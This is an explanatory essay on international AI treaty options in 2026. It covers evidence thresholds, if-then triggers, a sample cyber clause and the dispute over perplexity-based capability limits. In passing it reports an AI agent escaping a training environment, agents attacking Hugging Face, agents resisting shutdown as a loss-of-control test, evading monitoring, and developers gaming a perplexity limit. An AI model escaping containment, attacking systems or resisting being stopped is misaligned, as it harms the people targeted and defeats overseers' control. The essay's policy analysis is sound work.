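India belongs to the Group of 77 and hosted the February summit. In guidelines published in November 2025, its government judged that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that it did not yet need a separate AI law. This position is partly an objection about evidence, but it concerns national law and doesn't show what India would accept in a treaty.

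Most of these governments accept that the hazard is real, and they differ mainly on the last question. In the positions listed in the table, no government gives a probability of catastrophe or states how high it would have to be to justify a treaty, so it is hard to know what evidence would change a government's mind.

### Countries that can't test frontier models

Few governments can check claims about frontier models for themselves. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, but it also requires skilled staff and the developer's permission.

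A government that can't test AI models has to rely on what companies, or the countries where they are based, say about them. If it signs a treaty before it has an independent source of evidence, it may accept duties that suit those countries better than its own citizens. Secretary-General António Guterres made this case for the panel in February, saying it would let all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity.

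**Common rules.** The same government could argue that evidence is little use to a country with no power over the developers. A Liberian official who sees an alarming test result can't call the company or restrict its exports, as an American official can. That may be why Liberia's UN ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned in September that today's hesitation could lead to catastrophe. When Guterres presented the panel's report in July, he told governments "do not wait", arguing that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have. This was his own conclusion, not the panel's, and he didn't say in that message that the rules had to be binding.

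For a country with few doctors or teachers, the most immediate AI risk may be lack of access to the technology. Restrictive rules could make that worse if developers responded by offering their best models only in rich markets. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 in 2025, stressed that the bloc still demanded help with building capacity, even though it had been flexible in negotiations.

Countries that agree completely about the evidence could still disagree about a rule, because they would not share its costs and benefits equally. Take the earlier invented rule, which costs $50 billion and prevents $2,000 billion in losses if the hazard is real. Suppose the United States would bear 60% of the cost, because the developers are American, and receive 25% of the benefit. Its threshold would be $30 billion ÷ $500 billion, or 6%. A small country that bore 0.2% of the cost and received 1% of the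 benefit would have a threshold of $0.1 billion ÷ $20 billion, or 0.5%. If both put the chance that the hazard is real at 3%, the small country should support the rule and the United States should reject it. But if the rule also kept useful models out of the small country, at a further cost of $1.4 billion, the small country's threshold would rise to 7.5% and it should reject the rule too.

At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, governments discussed all three demands without ranking them. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for better access, stronger international cooperation and a move from abstract ethics to putting rules into practice. Guterres said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. Almost every country could support such a broad agenda, but it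 gave negotiators no order in which to proceed.

A treaty could combine the three. Developers' home countries might share test results and incident reports, while poorer countries received funding for their own testers and a promise of access to models that passed. The burden would fall mostly on the United States and China, so the treaty would need to offer them something too, such as early warnings from countries where their models had failed.

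### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council, the White House announced an agreement on AI with China. During President Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had earlier discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

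The agreement suggests that Washington sees some risks as worth discussing with other countries, and that American officials find a small forum, where they deal directly with the only comparable power, more acceptable than the UN. But a channel for warnings doesn't oblige either side to use it, and a government might keep quiet about an incident that revealed a weakness or a secret capability. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal limited to incidents that threaten national security, which would leave out most of what other countries might want to know.

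Other countries gain if the channel prevents a disaster, but they have no right to the information that passes through it.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments can start writing rules before they agree whether the rules will be binding. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

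The decision took 13 years of discussion. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both could accept the decision, probably because it committed them to neither a binding nor a nonbinding agreement. Three days later, Guterres again called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

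The legal question is still open because governments disagree about military advantage and about who may limit it. As Guterres told the Security Council, armies already use AI to help choose targets in war, so more proof that the weapons exist would not resolve the dispute.

Negotiators on frontier models could copy the method by first agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, what a report must contain and how to test a model for dangerous skills, then deciding later whether to put the text into a treaty. Sceptical governments would then judge a specific obligation instead of "global governance" in general. Countries that wanted a binding rule could adopt the text as a treaty among themselves while others used it as guidance.

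Leaving the legal status open carries a risk. Governments may accept strong wording because they expect it to remain voluntary, then refuse to make it binding, or they may weaken every sentence in case it becomes law. Thirteen years of talks before drafting begins would also be far too slow for frontier models. The method is therefore most promising for a short text on incident reports, where the United States and China have already accepted the basic idea between themselves.

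## Findings that could settle the question

Governments that resist an AI treaty rarely say what evidence would change their minds, and most people who want one don't either. Nobody had agreed beforehand what to conclude from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so both sides could interpret it to fit their existing views. States could avoid this by deciding in advance which findings would count as evidence for or against binding rules, and how they would respond to them.

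### What should change minds

| Risk | Should move a sceptic towards a rule | Should move a supporter away from one | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A laboratory trial with about 430 novices per group in which AI doubles the success rate | A trial of that size, with the newest models and no safeguards, that rules out a doubling | Government institutes, with access from developers |
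| Cyberattack | Models break into well-defended test networks, and losses from real break-ins rise as access spreads | Losses stay flat or fall for two years while models get much better at hacking | Testing institutes, insurers and national cybersecurity agencies |
| Loss of control | Agents with solvable tasks and clear limits repeatedly resist attempts to stop them, at several companies | The same agents almost never do so, in tests that still work when a model recognises them | Outside investigators working inside the companies |
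| Fraud and deepfakes | Most losses involve offenders or websites abroad, and requests for help from other governments fail | Countries that regulate platforms and banks at home cut losses as much as countries that also cooperate | Statistical offices, banks and police |

The decisive findings bear on different parts of the four-part test for different risks. People still disagree about whether loss of control is a real hazard, so experiments on agents matter most there. Nobody seriously doubts that criminals use AI for fraud, so another demonstration would add little, and evidence on whether national law is enough would be more useful.

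A supporter of a rule can always answer a reassuring result by saying that next year's models will be different. That is a fair reply, but someone who would give it every time isn't relying on evidence. As a compromise, a well-run trial with a reassuring result could count against a rule for a year, after which researchers would have to repeat it with newer models.

New findings won't persuade governments that object to binding rules for reasons other than evidence, as Washington mostly does. But a government that rejects global governance can still care whether a foreign model can break into its power grid.

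### From company promises to triggers

A trigger turns a finding into a rule. States would agree in advance on its four parts: a measure, a threshold, a verifier who decides whether a model has crossed it, and the consequence if it has.

The idea grew out of promises by AI companies. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes the pattern: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and delays the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming can still agree on what to do if it does.

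The largest developers now have policies of this kind. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. The policies name who decides, but each company still sets and checks its own thresholds.

Companies can also weaken the safeguards tied to their thresholds. Mengesha points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This makes sense for one company, which might otherwise lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every company reserved the same right, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. This is one of the better arguments for a binding rule, because a company has less reason to keep going if it knows its rivals must stop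 too.

Some people who want strong evidence before strict rules, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, signed a 2024 article that called for a blueprint of policy responses to "different societal conditions". Such a blueprint would in effect list the conditions that trigger each response. Casper and colleagues found the article vague. Setting a numerical threshold for each trigger would fix that.

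### A clause for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network could be the starting point for a clause on hacking. The figures here are illustrative.

| Part | What the clause would say |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of attempts in which the model takes full control of a private test network with active defenders |
| Threshold | One confirmed success in 30 attempts |
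| Verifier | Two government institutes from different countries, using a version of the model without its usual safeguards |
| Consequence | For six months, the developer may not publish the weights and may offer the model's full hacking ability only to approved defenders |

The number of attempts matters a lot. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail every attempt in 35% of ten-attempt tests, and the rule would not apply to it. With 30 attempts, the chance of this falls to about 4%, but false alarms become more common. A model with a 1% success rate would cross the threshold in 26% of tests, though it is debatable whether that is a false alarm, since an attacker can keep trying. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true.

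The test would have to happen when training ends, not when the product goes on sale, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. Approved defenders would keep access to find and fix flaws first, as Firefox's developers did.

The clause also needs conditions for ending the limits. They could end early if the model failed 30 new attempts with its safeguards on and the institutes couldn't bypass those safeguards. Otherwise, the limits would expire after six months unless the institutes found that the danger remained. The drawback is that a developer might just wait for them to expire.

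If governments were free to raise the threshold, they could do so whenever one of their own companies came close to it. To prevent this, negotiators could borrow from the Montreal Protocol and keep the agreed threshold in place unless a large majority voted to change it.

### The calls to slow down

People inside the leading AI companies began to propose limits of their own in 2026, starting in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,134, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count from 29 July.

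By September, executives were asking for the same thing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a growing belief among them that no company can safely slow down alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI tried to do so alone that month, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company says it did this "at a real competitive cost". The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

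The White House preferred a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it with President Trump at the end of September, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

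Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five main elements:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the company.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the company, with access much like an employee's.
- A much stronger model must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it helps to build the next one.
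- The government can block training that it considers too risky.

The assessments, tests and evaluators would produce evidence, while the waiting period and the power to block training would restrict development. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable when the companies asking for a rule already lead the market, but parts of the plan fit it poorly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. An industry writing a law to suit itself would usually want the opposite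 on both points. Capture seems more likely in the details, especially in the choice of what to measure.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that continuing to build AI and limiting it both help keep people in control. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier.

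Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of ln(probability given to each token that actually came next)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, and lower is better for both. GPT-3.5's perplexity was then about 2.7, equivalent to an average choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between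 two.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI progress comes mainly from better prediction of very large amounts of text. A limit on perplexity could therefore catch dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, while the cyber clause detects only hacking.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's figures, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

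A limit based on perplexity would miss the second stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good answers and actions (reinforcement learning). Perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, reflects only pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, cites Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. In another of his examples, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's.

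**It is easy to game.** A developer could change the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

**It could push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this training carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had a similar problem before they attacked Hugging Face, because some of their tasks were impossible.

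OpenAI's history supports the objection about missed progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's perplexity figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the advances in reasoning that made models useful for long tasks came in those years, and a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to prevent them.

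A limit might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. The slowdown could be much smaller, though. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

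### Gaming and comparing the scores

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how to game such a limit. A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

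Honest companies could also get scores that aren't comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.81. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit first. Kaplan therefore had a commercial reason to object. But auditors could correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters, and the argument about reinforcement learning would still hold.

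Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems. According to Larsen and colleagues, the original post named the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak link to tests of specific dangers, progress outside pretraining, and the fact that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The proposal's larger weakness is that it contains only one part of a trigger, the measure. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In a comment on the post *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is harsh but fair for now, though OpenAI has at least given outsiders figures that companies normally keep secret.

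Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They see it as a first standard that companies could improve later. They mainly worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit then ended, or a company broke it, the unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. Anyone who stole the methods could make that jump without waiting for either to happen. The limit would still be worthwhile if the extra time were more valuable than a slower pace later, which depends on how people used the time.

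### Secrecy and verification

Other measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to check. Kaplan also wants to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

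An outsider can't reproduce any of these from public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's October assessment. That arrangement can work for a company but not for a treaty, because Chinese officials would not accept a limit on their developers based on an American report with key evidence redacted. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, but the US government seems very unlikely to allow a Chinese government institute to be one of them.

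A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers computing limits to any limit on capability. But one METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better guide, since developers keep getting more from the same chips. Negotiators may have to combine a measure they can check with one that tracks the danger more closely, and accept that both will sometimes be wrong.

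Stein-Perlman also argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki suggests tying the first limit to a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring the reasoning that models write out. That is more precise than "adequate safeguards", but researchers would still have to agree on what the new method must detect.

### Open-weight models

Any limit on the leading companies gives the world only as much time as their followers need to catch up. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In hacking, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are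 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

Suppose a closed American model crossed the threshold in the cyber clause in January. If the lag held, anyone could download a model with similar skills by July or August, about when the six-month restriction would end. The restriction would still be useful if defenders spent those months fixing their software. But it would protect nobody afterwards unless it also covered developers who publish weights, which would conflict with China's support for open-source AI.

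The followers' lag behind the leaders can change. Followers might slow down if the leaders did, since some of them learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers. They might also overtake the leaders if the limit didn't apply to them.

Open weights make verification easier. Anyone can measure the perplexity or hacking skill of a model they have downloaded, without asking its developer. By then it is too late to stop the model from spreading, so a treaty would have to require the test before publication.

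### Duties now, limits later

States could put both kinds of rule into one treaty. Duties to test models and report incidents would apply from the start, because they need less evidence to justify them. The treaty would also set out restrictions that would take effect only if a trigger was met, instead of leaving them to later talks as a framework treaty can.

The earlier arithmetic shows why this could be worthwhile. Let h be the chance that the trigger fires if the hazard is real, and f the chance that it fires if it isn't. If the restriction still prevents the full loss B when it takes effect, its expected net benefit is

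p × h × B − [p × h + (1 − p) × f] × C

The invented ban would prevent $2,000 billion in losses at a cost of $800 billion. With p at 10%, adopting it immediately would lose $600 billion on average. If it applied only after a trigger with h at 80% and f at 10%, the expected benefit would be $160 billion and the expected cost $136 billion, for a net gain of $24 billion. If f were 20%, the ban would lose $48 billion. A trigger can therefore justify a rule that present evidence doesn't, but only if the trigger is fairly accurate. Nobody has measured h or f for any AI test.

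Sceptics would object that a government signing such a treaty accepts a restriction before seeing the evidence for it. Triggers are meant to secure agreement in advance, but this is a real loss of control, especially for the United States, whose companies would probably reach the thresholds first. A right to opt out once the trigger was met would reassure the United States but make the promise nearly worthless to everyone else. An expiry date is a better compromise, because governments would know that a mistaken restriction would end.

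People who want immediate limits object instead that a trigger may fire too late, after a company has used a dangerous model internally for months or someone has published its weights. It may also never fire, because negotiators could set the threshold so high that no model reaches it, then cite the treaty as proof that they had acted. The reports required from the start would make this easier to notice, since other governments could see how close models were getting to the threshold.

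States may also struggle to agree on a threshold. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows the danger point for AI either. States could choose a threshold and treat it as the danger point, but each would have to believe that the others would respect it despite the limited scientific evidence for it.

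Mengesha's proposal doesn't require everyone to agree on a common threshold for action. Governments, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan with a public registry, stating what they would do if certain events occurred and what resources they had set aside. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if those events occurred and they failed to act. Mengesha thinks that openness may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without a legal commitment. A registry would reveal which governments couldn't name any finding that would lead them to act, though it wouldn't stop a reckless developer.
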